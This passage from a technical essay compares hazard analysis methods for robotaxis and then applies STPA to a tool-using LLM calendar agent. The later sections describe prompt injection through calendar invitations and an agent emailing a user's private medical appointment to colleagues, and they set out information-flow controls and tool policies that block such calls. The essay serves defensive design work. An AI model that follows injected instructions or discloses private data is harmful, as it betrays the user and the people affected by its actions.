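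| STPA only | 9 | 11 |
| FMEA only | 8 | 8 |

The hazards each method missed are more informative than the totals. STPA listed at least three ways the car could brake for no reason, none of which FMEA listed. STPA missed a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which shared the highest risk score in the FMEA table. A team using only one method would therefore have missed something important. STPA also gave more detailed causes for the hazards that both methods found.

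This result contradicts Leveson and Thomas's statement, published a few months later, that in all the comparisons STPA found everything the older methods did. But the analyst who used FMEA had 20 years of experience in industry, while the one who used STPA had five years in research. With one person per method, nobody can separate the effect of the method from that of the person.

The matched lists also allow a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. FMEA found 11 of STPA's 22 hazards. If it found half of all the hazards in the system, its 19 imply a total of about 38, eight more than the two lists contain together. The true total would be higher if both methods tend to find the same obvious hazards, and lower if each tends to find what the other misses.

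### Why a longer list is not proof

Hazard analysis sorts possible situations into dangerous and safe, so a comparison of methods has to count false alarms as well as hits. An analyst who lists every conceivable situation as a hazard never misses one, but the list is not much use, like a classifier that labels every image "pedestrian".

*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors and Ergonomics* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) compared STPA with two other systems-based methods and found roughly the following. People using STPA listed the most risks, but their results were only weakly to moderately reliable (consistent when people repeated an analysis) and valid (matched to a reference). The other methods did not differ significantly from STPA on either measure. The study shows that the method that produces the longest list of risks need not be the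 most accurate. It did not include FMEA or fault trees, so it doesn't show that they are as good as STPA.

Analysts can also lengthen a list without learning anything, by splitting one hazard into several or by listing causes as unsafe control actions. Each added entry takes time to assess. Suppose one team lists 200 entries, of which 20 are real hazards, and another lists 60, of which 18 are real. At half a day per entry, the longer list takes 70 more days to assess and yields two more hazards. The extra work may well be worth it if one of the two could kill someone, but a count of entries doesn't measure severity.

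A second look at a design often finds something new, whatever the method. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes seminars and workshops in which 59 staff of the US nuclear regulator learned about STPA. Participants used it to find real control-system flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. That is encouraging, especially as they were beginners. But when the FMEA analyst in Sulaman and colleagues' study examined a system already analysed with STPA, he also found eight new hazards. To show that STPA itself made the difference, the regulator would have needed a second group of staff to review the same designs with FMEA for the same amount of time. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook, so he was not a neutral judge.

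### What a fair trial would need

The organisers of a fair trial could start by planting known flaws in a design. If the system joins a classifier to hand-written rules, the flaws should include the kinds of interface failure seen in Tempe, San Francisco and Baltimore County. For example, the policy could discard an object's history when its label changes, or have no label for a person under the car. Some parts of the design should be sound, so the trial can also measure false alarms.

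Independent teams would then analyse the design with different methods, given equal training and time. Testing teams makes more sense than testing individuals. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation*, a test of one of the other methods in Hulme and colleagues' study, found that individuals did poorly but that validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled their results. Judges who don't know which method each team used should decide which entries match a planted flaw, following a rule for merging duplicates agreed beforehand. They should also examine entries that match no planted flaw, because some may be real flaws the organisers missed.

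Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose one method finds 60% of planted flaws and another finds 45%. With 20 flaws in the design and one team using each method, the teams would find about 12 and 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about nine teams per method, even if all the teams were equally skilled.

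Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, or may favour the method the organisers know best. As another test, *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests comparing the causes an analysis identified with the hazards people report over the system's lifetime. Robotaxi companies have the records to do this, since regulators already make them report crashes and recalls.

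Later incidents can be misleading, though. If an analysis finds a hazard and engineers fix it, the hazard never appears in the records, so the records mostly contain hazards the analysis missed. One solution is to have extra teams analyse the system before release and keep their results sealed from the engineers. After an incident, someone can open the results and check which teams had predicted it. The company would have to agree in advance to unseal any finding that looked urgent, so that no deadly flaw stayed secret for the sake of the experiment.

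### Objections from practice

The results of STPA depend heavily on who does it. In practical guidance on the University of York's website, Stephan Baumgart and Sasikumar Punnekkat, of Volvo Autonomous Solutions and Mälardalen University, apply STPA to driverless hauling machines in a quarry. An operator can ask the central system for remote control of a machine. In a first brainstorming session, Baumgart and Punnekkat found 15 unsafe control actions, including the central system releasing a machine by mistake, so that it moves with nobody in control.

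The analysts decided that a late request for remote control would at worst frustrate the operator. That judgment is reasonable if operators take over only to start a machine in the morning or remove it for repair. But a team that imagined an operator taking over to keep a machine away from a person would have listed the late request as unsafe.

STPA's users reply that a team should have an experienced facilitator and members from different fields. Thomas and colleagues report that small, mixed teams can get consistent results. But the regulator's staff wrote that they did not yet understand what determines the quality of an analysis, and had no criteria for judging whether analysts were competent. A facilitator probably helps, but the regulator can't assume that every company's facilitator is good.

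Baumgart and Punnekkat also object that STPA examines one control action at a time, so it can miss dangerous combinations and cases where two parts of a system have conflicting information about its state. Such a conflict occurred in Baltimore County, where the safety office had cancelled the gun alert but the principal thought it was still active. Baumgart and Punnekkat propose adding Petri nets, diagrams that show how the parts of a system move from one state to another, so that a tester can check whether the parts can reach contradictory states. For a small response policy, a program that tries every sequence of labels can make a similar check.

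Another complaint is that the tables become very large and the analyst never knows when to stop. STPA's developers reply, in Sulaman and colleagues' summary, that an analyst looking for causes works down from a hazard and can stop as soon as an effective remedy is available. If alternating labels prevent braking, for example, the team can change how the policy counts labels without investigating every reason they might alternate.

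This works less well for the classifier. Adding training images is an effective remedy only if it reduces errors enough, which the team can't know until it measures the new error rate. The rule also gives analysts no way to judge when they have considered enough situations. Two teams working separately could at least compare their lists, as with the FMEA and STPA results, and keep looking for situations if the overlap is small.

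Finally, STPA offers little guidance on learned components. SAE J3187, the car industry's recommended practice for STPA, advises using fault trees or a form of FMEA for subsystems. Nouri and colleagues object that this disconnects the carmaker's analysis from the supplier's, so nobody can trace how a change in one affects the other. But the two analyses can use different methods and stay connected if both refer to the same numbered requirements. For example, the carmaker could use STPA to find that the car must recognise a person pushing a bicycle at least 1.7 seconds before impact, and give that requirement a reference number. The supplier could then use FMEA or HILLS to look for gaps in the training data that would make the car fail the requirement, and record its reference number beside each gap.

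## Do measured error rates hold in operation?

The risks calculated so far assume that the classifier makes errors as often in use as it did in testing, and that errors in successive images are independent. Fog can violate both assumptions at once. Păsăreanu and colleagues state both for TaxiNet, the network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. They assume that the mix of images never changes and that the test images are independent samples from it.

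### When errors come in runs

TaxiNet's guard rejects a single image with probability 17.9%, and ten rejections in a row make the system abort. If rejections were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be about 3.4 in 100 million. If whatever caused the first rejection persists through the other nine, as fog would, the probability is still 17.9%, about five million times higher.

Rejections probably fall between independent and fully persistent, but a little persistence is enough to account for most aborts. Suppose there is fog on 1% of runs, the guard rejects every image in fog, and other rejections are independent. The overall rejection rate can still be 17.9%, but the system now aborts on about 1% of runs.

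Even in the test data, the guard's rejection rate varied with the aircraft's heading. According to the published counts, it rejected 21% of images in which the aircraft pointed straight ahead and 5% of those in which it pointed left. The modelled aircraft stands still while the guard waits, so its heading stays the same. When it points straight ahead, ten rejections in a row are therefore more than five times as likely as the average rate implies.

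The same applies to missed pedestrians. The invented classifier from the first section misses a pedestrian in 10% of images. In the table, that rate stays fixed and only the length of a run of misses varies. Under Rule A, the car brakes if any of five images gets the label "pedestrian". Under Rule B, it brakes only if two images in a row get that label.

| Average length of a run of misses | Rule A: pedestrians missed per 100,000 | Rule B: pedestrians missed per 100,000 |
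| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 images (independent errors) | 1 | 1,261 |
| 2 images | 625 | 3,063 |
| 5 images | 4,096 | 6,516 |
| The whole approach | 10,000 | 10,000 |

For Rule A, the calculation is 0.1 × (1 − 1/*L*)⁴, where *L* is the average length of a run of misses. The classifier misses the first image with probability 0.1, and each miss is followed by another with probability 1 − 1/*L*. All four rows have the same confusion matrix, so nobody can use the matrix to tell which row describes a given car.

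*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports a similar effect in simulations of a car following another vehicle. Collisions became rarer as the software detected the vehicle ahead more often, but only up to a detection rate of about 75%. Above that, the length of the gaps between detections mattered much more.

Tracking software keeps a record of an object between detections, which makes short gaps harmless but not long ones. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If misses occurred independently in 10% of images, the probability of 14 in a row would be 10⁻¹⁴. If glare hid the stopped car throughout one approach in 10,000, the crash would be ten billion times as likely.

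Teams therefore need to measure how long errors last, and in which conditions. *The missing link* proposes a safety argument in which engineers use a formula to calculate the probability of a dangerous sequence of errors from errors in single frames. The formula can differ between conditions. For example, software that repeatedly misplaces an oncoming car may misjudge the car's speed and turn left in front of it, and rain or snow could cause several of these errors in succession. *PEM* (2023) lists other things that affect errors, including an object's position, size and material, and whether something hides it. Lidar works less well on dark surfaces, so errors in detecting a pedestrian in a dark coat can persist from one frame to the next.

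### One cause, many cars

A shared cause can also affect a whole fleet. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society quotes Waymo as saying that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests caused a backlog and delayed responses. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that some cars froze and caused traffic jams.

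Suppose 600 cars each ask for help once an hour and the remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute. If the cars ask at random times, about ten requests arrive each minute and the workers keep up. If all 600 ask in the same minute, the last car waits half an hour. The average hourly request rate is the same in both cases, and the delay can occur even if the classifier labels everything correctly.

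Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first. This is difficult if the software and the remote workers treat each car as independent.

### Ranges instead of single error rates

Three methods published in 2025 are meant to make calculated risks less dependent on a single set of test results. Cleaveland and colleagues keep the Markov-chain approach but replace each error rate with a range that should contain the true rate. In their example, a car brakes for a stationary obstacle, and the chance of detecting the obstacle depends on its distance.

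They divide the distance into bins, count detections in each bin and calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate. With ten bins, they would set each interval at 99.5% to be at least 95% sure that all ten are right. They then widen the intervals, because the detection rate can change within a bin. To decide by how much, they fit a smooth curve to all the data and take the difference between its highest and lowest values in the bin.

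One simulated detector finds the obstacle 62% of the time at 30 metres and 38% of the time at 40 metres. If it succeeds in 500 of 1,000 images taken between those distances, the 99.5% confidence interval is about 45.5% to 54.5%. Widening that interval by 24.5 percentage points on each side gives a range of 21% to 79%. The model checker uses whichever values in the ranges give the worst result. Narrower distance bins need less widening, but they contain fewer images, so their confidence intervals are wider.

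Cleaveland and colleagues also tested the method with YOLO11, an object detector, in the driving simulator CARLA. They collected 181,000 images by driving towards a red Toyota Prius at 6 m/s. They then ran 500 braking tests, starting 50 metres away at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of them, which puts the true crash rate between 62% and 70%. For every bin width they tried, the calculated range contained this whole interval. The earlier method of Badithela and colleagues, which uses single error rates, never gave a result that contained the true rate.

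That is good evidence against relying on single rates. But the guarantee holds only if the fitted curve varies at least as much within each bin as the real detection rate does. Cleaveland and colleagues say this was largely true in their tests. The confidence intervals also assume that the images are independent, but the 181,000 images came from 500 drives, about 360 from each.

A more serious limitation is that the ranges account for limited data but not for conditions that persist. Suppose a detector works every time on nine days in ten and fails every time on the other. A narrow range around 90% would be correct as an average, but the model would draw each label independently, so five misses in a row would have a modelled chance of around 1 in 100,000, when the true figure is 1 in 10.

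### A separate model for each condition

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* uses a separate confusion matrix for each persistent condition. The researchers divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet's overall heading accuracy was 70%, but the network labelled the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and only 53.87% of the dark ones, so the overall figure is a poor estimate for either condition.

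A scenario is 20 time steps in one condition. For each starting position, the researchers calculate the probability of an error, such as leaving the taxiway, and the probability of ending in each safe position. They put the error probabilities in a vector **b** and the probabilities of ending in each safe position in a matrix **A**. The error probabilities for scenario 1 followed by scenario 2 are then **b**₁ + **A**₁**b**₂.

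A small example in the paper has two safe positions. From the first, the system fails with probability 0.2, ends where it started with probability 0.6 and ends in the second position with probability 0.2. From the second, it fails with probability 0.1. If the system starts in the first position and goes through the scenario twice, it fails with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.34.

The TaxiNet results show how much persistence matters. These are the worst-case probabilities when the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centre line and pointing straight ahead:

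| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed | Mixed | 30.7% |

In the mixed case, the lighting in the model is drawn at random at every step, with bright and dark in the same proportions as in the dataset. Lighting on a real taxiway does not change like this from one step to the next. Mixing the data overstates the risk in good light by a factor of ten and understates the risk in the dark by nearly half. With separate results, an operator could decide to use the system only in good light.

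Even if the order of conditions is unknown, the researchers can calculate an upper limit on the probability of an error. They look for a set of starting conditions that every scenario preserves and from which no scenario has an error probability above some value ε. The probability of an error after *k* scenarios is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)*ᵏ*. For any mix of bright and dark, they found an ε of 0.306, which gives a limit of 52% after two scenarios and 84% after five. These limits are valid but too high to be much use.

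Calculations for known sequences were more useful. In a second test, a simulated racing car used lidar to drive around a track. From a good starting position, the worst-case probability of failure was 6.9% for four right turns and 33.8% for four left turns, so designers would know to improve left turns. But the simulated car always had correct information about which kind of turn it was on, and a real car would have to infer this from its sensor data.

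The method also needs someone to list the conditions and collect data for each one. The researchers leave gradual changes for later work, so dusk would have to count as either bright or dark. Within each condition, the method still treats errors as independent, so low sun that blinds the camera for ten seconds needs its own condition. Otherwise, the calculation will spread the resulting errors over every bright day.

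### Checking the model somewhere new

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) add a check on whether the model still applies in a new environment. They build ranges of error rates and calculate a minimum probability of safety, much as Cleaveland and colleagues do. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that the error rates there fall within the original ranges.

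For example, suppose the old range for a detection rate is 85% to 95%. The method starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. If the detector then finds 90 of 100 objects in the new environment, there is about an 89% chance that its true rate is within the range. If it finds only 80, the chance is about 7%. The team can then make a statement such as "we are 89% confident that the system is safe at least 95% of the time". When conditions change, the confidence falls, and the team can see that the safety figure may no longer apply.

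In the first test, a simulated agent had to reach a target about 14 units away without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the target's position. In four unchanged environments, every run succeeded, and the method gave confidences of 65% to 78%. In ten environments where the estimates were off by 2.45 units or more, between 2.5% and 50.5% of runs succeeded, and the confidence was zero each time.

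Peper and colleagues left out environments with smaller shifts because they could not clearly determine whether the model still applied there, which makes this perfect separation less impressive. A team most needs help in those environments, since a system that fails half the time is easy to notice.

The confidence figures are also medians over the small tiles into which the model divides the space, so nearly half the tiles could have much lower confidence. The theorem behind the method applies only if the error rates in all the tiles are within their ranges at once. With 576 tiles, 99% confidence in each would give only a 0.3% chance that all are within range. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little data made the lowest value unreliable. The median is a sensible way to detect change, but it does not provide the theorem's guarantee.

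The minimum probability of safety also depends on the size of the tiles. Halving their width raised this minimum from 3.6% to 99.98% without any change to the system, so a low figure may mean only that the model is coarse.

In the second test, a network estimated a toy car's position from noisy images while the car tried to climb a hill. The calculated minimum was 99.91% from two starting points, but at both the car was already near the top and moving at or close to full speed. To use the method in a real car, a team would also need to know the true positions of objects in the new environment and collect the data before conditions changed again.

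### Testing every condition within limits

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes a way to verify such systems without using error rates. The researchers train a small network to generate the image a car's camera would capture at a given distance from an obstacle, under given conditions such as lighting. They then try to prove that the car stops in time under every condition within set limits. The proof allows conditions to change or stay the same at each step, so it does not assume that errors are independent.

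They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. With colour images, they proved that the car was safe in 4,677 cells and found failures in 3,498. The other 1,825 are unresolved, nearly all because the computation has not reached them yet. Most of the failures result mainly from the car's limited braking. In the model, it can slow at no more than about 7.9 m/s², so it would hit the obstacle from about 32% of the combinations of distance and speed even with perfect perception.

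The proof applies to images produced by the drawing network, and nothing guarantees that these match a real camera's. The images are only 32 pixels wide and come from a simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues replaced the original perception network with one that is easier to verify. In a cell they have proved safe, the modelled car would stop even if an attacker controlled the lighting, but the proof does not cover an attacker who changes the scene in a way that the drawing network cannot depict.

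### When someone chooses the input

A measured error rate is an average that weights each input by how often it occurred in the test data, but an attacker can choose an input that hardly ever occurred there. Suppose a classifier misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and every pedestrian it misses is wearing the same unusual pattern. Its recall is 99.9%, but it misses anyone wearing that pattern in every image, so neither Rule A nor Rule B makes the car brake. Testing on more images with the same mix of inputs would only make the 99.9% estimate more precise.

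Real errors can be almost this concentrated, as with SMIRK's guard, where nearly all the added misses involved one simulated construction worker.

Attackers can also keep trying. If a random change to an input fools a classifier once in 10,000 attempts, an attacker who tests 10,000 independent changes has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and may then be able to reuse it.

None of the three 2025 methods solves this problem. Cleaveland and colleagues' ranges describe ordinary images, and Peper and colleagues' check is finished before an attacker arrives. A team could treat a known attack as a scenario with its own confusion matrix, but attackers can switch to a different one. Having people try to fool the system is more informative, although their failure to find an attack would not prove that none exists.

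### Triggering a sensible rule

An attacker may not need to fool the classifier. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised Cruise and Waymo robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. A more accurate classifier would not have helped, because however the software labelled the cones, they were real objects, and it is sensible not to drive with an unexplained object in front of the sensors.

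The companies could not have estimated this risk from their driving records. Cones almost never land on bonnets by accident, so the calculated risk would have been close to zero. Once the protests began, how often it happened depended on how many activists took part. LLM agents have a related weakness to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads.

Programming cars to ignore cones would be a poor solution, because a car might then drive with a blocked sensor. Having them pull over automatically is also risky, since a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while doing so. A remote worker could instead check the cameras and move the car slowly to the kerb, but a coordinated protest could stop many cars at once and overwhelm the remote workers, as the power cut did.

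### What STPA-Sec adds

William Young and Nancy Leveson proposed STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for security, in 2013. Analysts still start from losses and the control structure rather than from a list of likely attackers. The main addition is that, when they look for the causes of an unsafe control action, they also ask how someone could cause it deliberately. An attacker might forge, block or delay feedback, or create a real situation that triggers the wrong response.

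In the cone case, one possible loss is an ambulance arriving too late. The unsafe control action is the response policy keeping the car stationary in a traffic lane for too long. Analysts who consider only accidents might blame a faulty sensor and ask for a more reliable one. With STPA-Sec, they would also consider a person who puts something on the car, or on 50 cars in the same evening. The company could then require that every car stopped by an object on its bonnet be out of the traffic lane within, say, ten minutes, even when 50 cars stop within the same hour. It can test this with a drill.

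STPA's lack of probabilities is less of a drawback here, because nobody can measure in advance how often attackers will act. But analysts cannot use STPA-Sec to find the inputs that fool a particular network. People have to attack the network itself to find those. As with ordinary STPA, analysts also have to rank the scenarios themselves. Past frequency is a poor guide to which to fix first, so a company would do better to consider how much harm each attack could do and how little effort it would take, since some attacks, such as putting a cone on a bonnet, take a few seconds and no technical skill.

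## Hazard analysis of a narrow LLM agent with tools

An LLM agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop. A program sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model replies either with text for the user or with a tool call, which names a tool and gives its inputs. If the model calls a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

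The model only writes the call. The surrounding program decides whether to run it, and can apply written rules when it does. A tool policy can permit the call, block it, require another call or refer the matter to a person. A classifier may score the call first, for example by estimating how likely an email is to contain private data. The policy then compares the score with a threshold, as SMIRK does for pedestrians.

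In the cars discussed so far, the classifier chooses one of a few labels, and people have written a response to each. An agent's model writes the action itself. The list of tools is fixed, but an email can contain any text, so no confusion matrix can list everything the model might output, and no program can try every case, as one could with the 1,024 label sequences in the invented braking system. A tool policy has to rely on facts with a limited range, such as which tool the model is calling, whether the recipient was invited to a meeting, and which calls came before.

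Some rules can't be checked from such facts alone. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) contrasts a daily cap on payments, which a program can check exactly, with a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved people. Only a fallible judge can tell whether a text contains personal data, and the agent's loop gives that judge several chances to be wrong. If a classifier misses 2% of emails that disclose personal data, and the agent rewrites a blocked email up to four times, a disclosure gets through 9.6% of the time, assuming independent errors. An exact rule about recipients would block all five attempts.

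### A rescheduled meeting

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent whose only job is to resolve clashes in a user's calendar. The agent has three tools: `list_events` reads the calendar, `update_event` changes an event, and `send_email` sends an email.

In the example, the user adds an appointment at noon the next day for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. It clashes with a one-hour meeting with Bob, so the agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment.

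The agent put private details from the calendar into an email to colleagues. Nobody had attacked the agent, and every tool worked. The calendar is supposed to hold private details, and the email tool is supposed to reach colleagues. The user had approved the new time but had not approved the wording of the email.

Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to find such problems in advance. They list the people affected, ask what each of them values, turn each value into a loss, and look for behaviour that could cause it:

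| Who is affected | Loss | Dangerous behaviour | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user | Private information gets out | An email includes private details | Emails contain only essential event details unless the user authorises more |
| Other attendees | They learn of a change too late | The agent changes an event without telling them | The agent promptly notifies every other attendee |

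This version leaves out the four types of unsafe control action. Considering them would have added at least two cases. The agent might email people before the calendar has accepted the change, or stop after notifying half of them. Doshi and colleagues also mention that the agent could overwrite or delete an important event, which neither requirement covers.

A program can't check whether a detail is "essential" or "private", so they turn the requirements into two rules that it can check:

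- **Data flow:** an event's details are private to anyone who is not attending it, and anything derived from private information is at least as private. An email must leave out whatever is private to its recipient.
- **Ordering:** one email to every attendee must directly follow each call to `update_event`.

The data-flow rule uses the guest list already in the calendar, so it needs no learned judgement of what is embarrassing. Bob isn't attending the appointment, so the rule treats its details as private from him whether the user is going to a clinic or a barber.

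Doshi and colleagues then enforce the rules in four tiers:

| Tier | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block | The policy refuses the call | Private data would go into an email |
| Require | The policy demands a further call | Each attendee must get an email after an update |
| Allow | The call runs without a question | The first email to each attendee after an update |
| Confirm | The user decides | The agent wants to include private information |

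Developers can set the tiers more or less strictly. A cautious team might block all email once the agent has read the calendar, while another might allow any email that follows an approved template. *RTBAS* (2025) describes a system that relies on the last tier, stopping to ask the user to confirm any call that would break its data-flow policy. But people who get too many of these requests may stop reading them.

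### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control can enforce the data-flow rule. The system labels data, updates the labels when data is combined, and checks them before any data leaves the system. In FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, one label can list who may read the data. If a text draws on two sources, only people who may read both sources may read the text. A second label records whether the data is trusted, and one untrusted source makes the result untrusted.

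In the calendar example, only the user may read the appointment, while the user and Bob may both read the meeting. Once `list_events` has returned both, the label of the whole conversation is

{user} ∩ {user, Bob} = {user}.

Any email the model now writes gets the same label. Bob isn't on it, so the policy blocks the email.

That prevents the disclosure, but it also blocks a harmless email that gives only the new time, because the system cannot determine which parts of the conversation the model used. The ordering rule now requires an email that the data-flow rule forbids. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme form of this "label explosion", in which labels spread until everything has every label and they no longer distinguish anything.

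The remedy is to keep the appointment out of the model's context. Doshi and colleagues suggest masking unrelated events before the model writes the email. FIDES stores restricted results in variables, so the model receives only a variable's name and can pass the contents to another tool without reading them. If the agent needs information from the contents, a separate model without tools reads them and answers in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so the policy may allow it. A choice among eight hourly slots carries at most three bits, which is enough to tell Bob the new time but not why it changed.

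The labels in FIDES track only direct flows of data. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sees which calls an agent makes may still infer something about private data. If the agent moves meetings only when they clash, Bob can infer from its email that the user has something else at noon. Preventing such inferences would mean forbidding nearly every outgoing message after the agent has read private data, so accepting them seems right for a calendar. Accepting them is riskier when the agent can choose among many permitted actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises FIDES because such choices can leak data efficiently. An agent that picks one of 1,024 permitted messages according to a private record can reveal ten bits with each message.

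Commercial software already uses inherited labels. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) reports that since July 2026, files generated by Microsoft 365 Copilot have inherited the strictest sensitivity label among their sources.

### What the Alloy check proved

Doshi and colleagues checked their rules in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. Their model contains execution steps, tools and messages, with labels for confidentiality and integrity. They define a leak as private data reaching a tool that isn't authorised to receive it. The Alloy Analyzer then searches all possible sequences of steps, up to a fixed size, for a leak.

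Without the rules, the program quickly found a leak, such as private data in an external email. With the rules and the confirmation steps, it found none. It also found safe sequences in which the agent creates an event, reschedules it and emails the participants, which shows that the policy did not avoid leaks by blocking everything.

The search is exhaustive only within its bound. Three tools allow 1,092 sequences of one to six calls, and a search limited to six calls would miss a leak that needs seven. Doshi and colleagues do not give their bound.

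The check covered a model of an agent rather than a deployed system, so no language model wrote an email and no program intercepted a real tool call. It showed that, within the bound, the rules prevent the leaks defined in the model if every label is correct and every call goes through the policy. In January 2026, the software to enforce the rules on real calls was still future work.

The data-flow rule also has a gap, because it restricts only `send_email`. If the agent writes the reason for the change into the description of Bob's meeting, Bob can read about the appointment in his calendar. A team should apply the rule to every tool whose effects other people can see.

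### Wrong labels

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Doshi and colleagues want MCP to require labels for what each tool can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. A label could also be "unsure", which would prompt a question to the user. The invented braking system had no "unsure" label, and its policy treated unrecognised objects as harmless.

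MCP's existing tool labels are optional. Model Context Protocol (2026) calls them hints and warns that a provider can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. By default, a tool without labels counts as potentially destructive, but not all software applies this default strictly. Labels for trust and sensitivity were still in draft in March 2026.

A classifier could fill in missing labels, but then the guarantee depends on its error rate. If it mislabels 1% of private events as public and the agent reads 20 private events, there is an 18% chance that at least one has the wrong label, assuming independent errors. The policy would let that event through every time. *APPA* (2026) limits the damage by setting in advance how far a classifier may relax a label.

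The guest list doesn't depend on the classifier, but it can still contain human errors. If the user accidentally invites the whole team to the medical appointment, the data-flow rule allows the agent to email them the details.

Software can also fail to act on a correct label. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that Copilot Chat summarised emails in users' Sent and Draft folders despite confidentiality labels and policies meant to prevent this. Microsoft identified the bug in January 2026. According to Ada Derana's *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot*, Microsoft said nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, so the harm may have been small. A check of the rules alone, like the one in Alloy, would not have found the bug.

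### Text that gives instructions

Prompt injection works when the model follows instructions hidden in an email or a web page as if they came from the user. The Model Context Protocol post describes a demonstration in which researchers put such instructions in a Google Calendar event's description.

The calendar agent is exposed to this if strangers can send the user invitations. The data-flow rule would block an injected instruction to email the user's appointments to an attacker. But neither rule limits which events the agent may change, so the agent could still follow an instruction to move all of tomorrow's meetings to midnight, and the ordering rule would then require it to announce the new times.

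Costa and colleagues close this gap with a policy that permits a consequential tool call only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to make it. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks and attacks. For the calendar agent, such a policy requires either hiding the text of strangers' invitations from the model in variables or having the user approve changes made after the model has read that text.

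Newer models are harder to fool. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that, without any policy, every model it tested resisted all 105 attacks in one part of AgentDojo. But it also notes that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5.

### When a required email does harm

A policy can block a call, but it cannot make the model write one. Ray shows that a check before each action cannot enforce the rule "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". Nobody can take back the payment if the confirmation never comes, and blocking the payment would also stop agents that were going to confirm it.

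The calendar agent's ordering rule is somewhat easier to enforce. Because the emails must come directly after the update, the policy can block every other call until the agent has sent them. But the emails may still go unsent if the agent stops or the mail server fails. Combining the two steps in one tool would be safer, because ordinary code would then send the emails once the calendar had confirmed the change, and retry any that failed.

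Following the rule can also cause harm. If the agent corrects a spelling mistake in an event with 200 guests, it has to send 200 emails. The rule applies to every call to `update_event`, even a failed one, so attendees could be notified of a change that never happened.

The result is worse if Bob uses the same agent and both agents act without asking. The user's agent moves the meeting to 3 p.m., when Bob is busy. Bob's agent moves it back to noon, when the user is busy, and the cycle repeats. Both agents follow the ordering rule throughout. If the meeting has ten other attendees and the agents move it once a minute, those attendees get a total of 600 emails in an hour.

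An analyst could find this loop by including Bob's agent in the control structure. The system could then require a person to approve any further change once agents have moved an event twice in a day. Engineers can test this requirement with two simulated users who have no free hour in common.

### Later implementations

Several groups have since run written rules on agents' actual tool calls, mostly in simulated tasks. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined an airline's customer-service agent, an in-car assistant and an agent for medical records in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, which shares three authors with the calendar paper. They judged that code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements (74%). Of these, 88 needed only simple checks, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The other five needed data-flow tracking or ordering rules, so the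 calendar agent's two rules are unusually demanding.

The other requirements depend on interpretation. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Developers could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but the agent would then refuse customers who ask in other words.

With GPT-5 as the model, the results were:

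| Agent | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, no run broke a rule, but this was guaranteed because the same code blocks the calls and counts the violations. The completion rates are more informative, since they show that the checks did not stop the agents from working. The airline agent's gain is only one task in 50, but the other two gains are statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked call helps because the error message explains what was wrong, so the model can then try something permitted.

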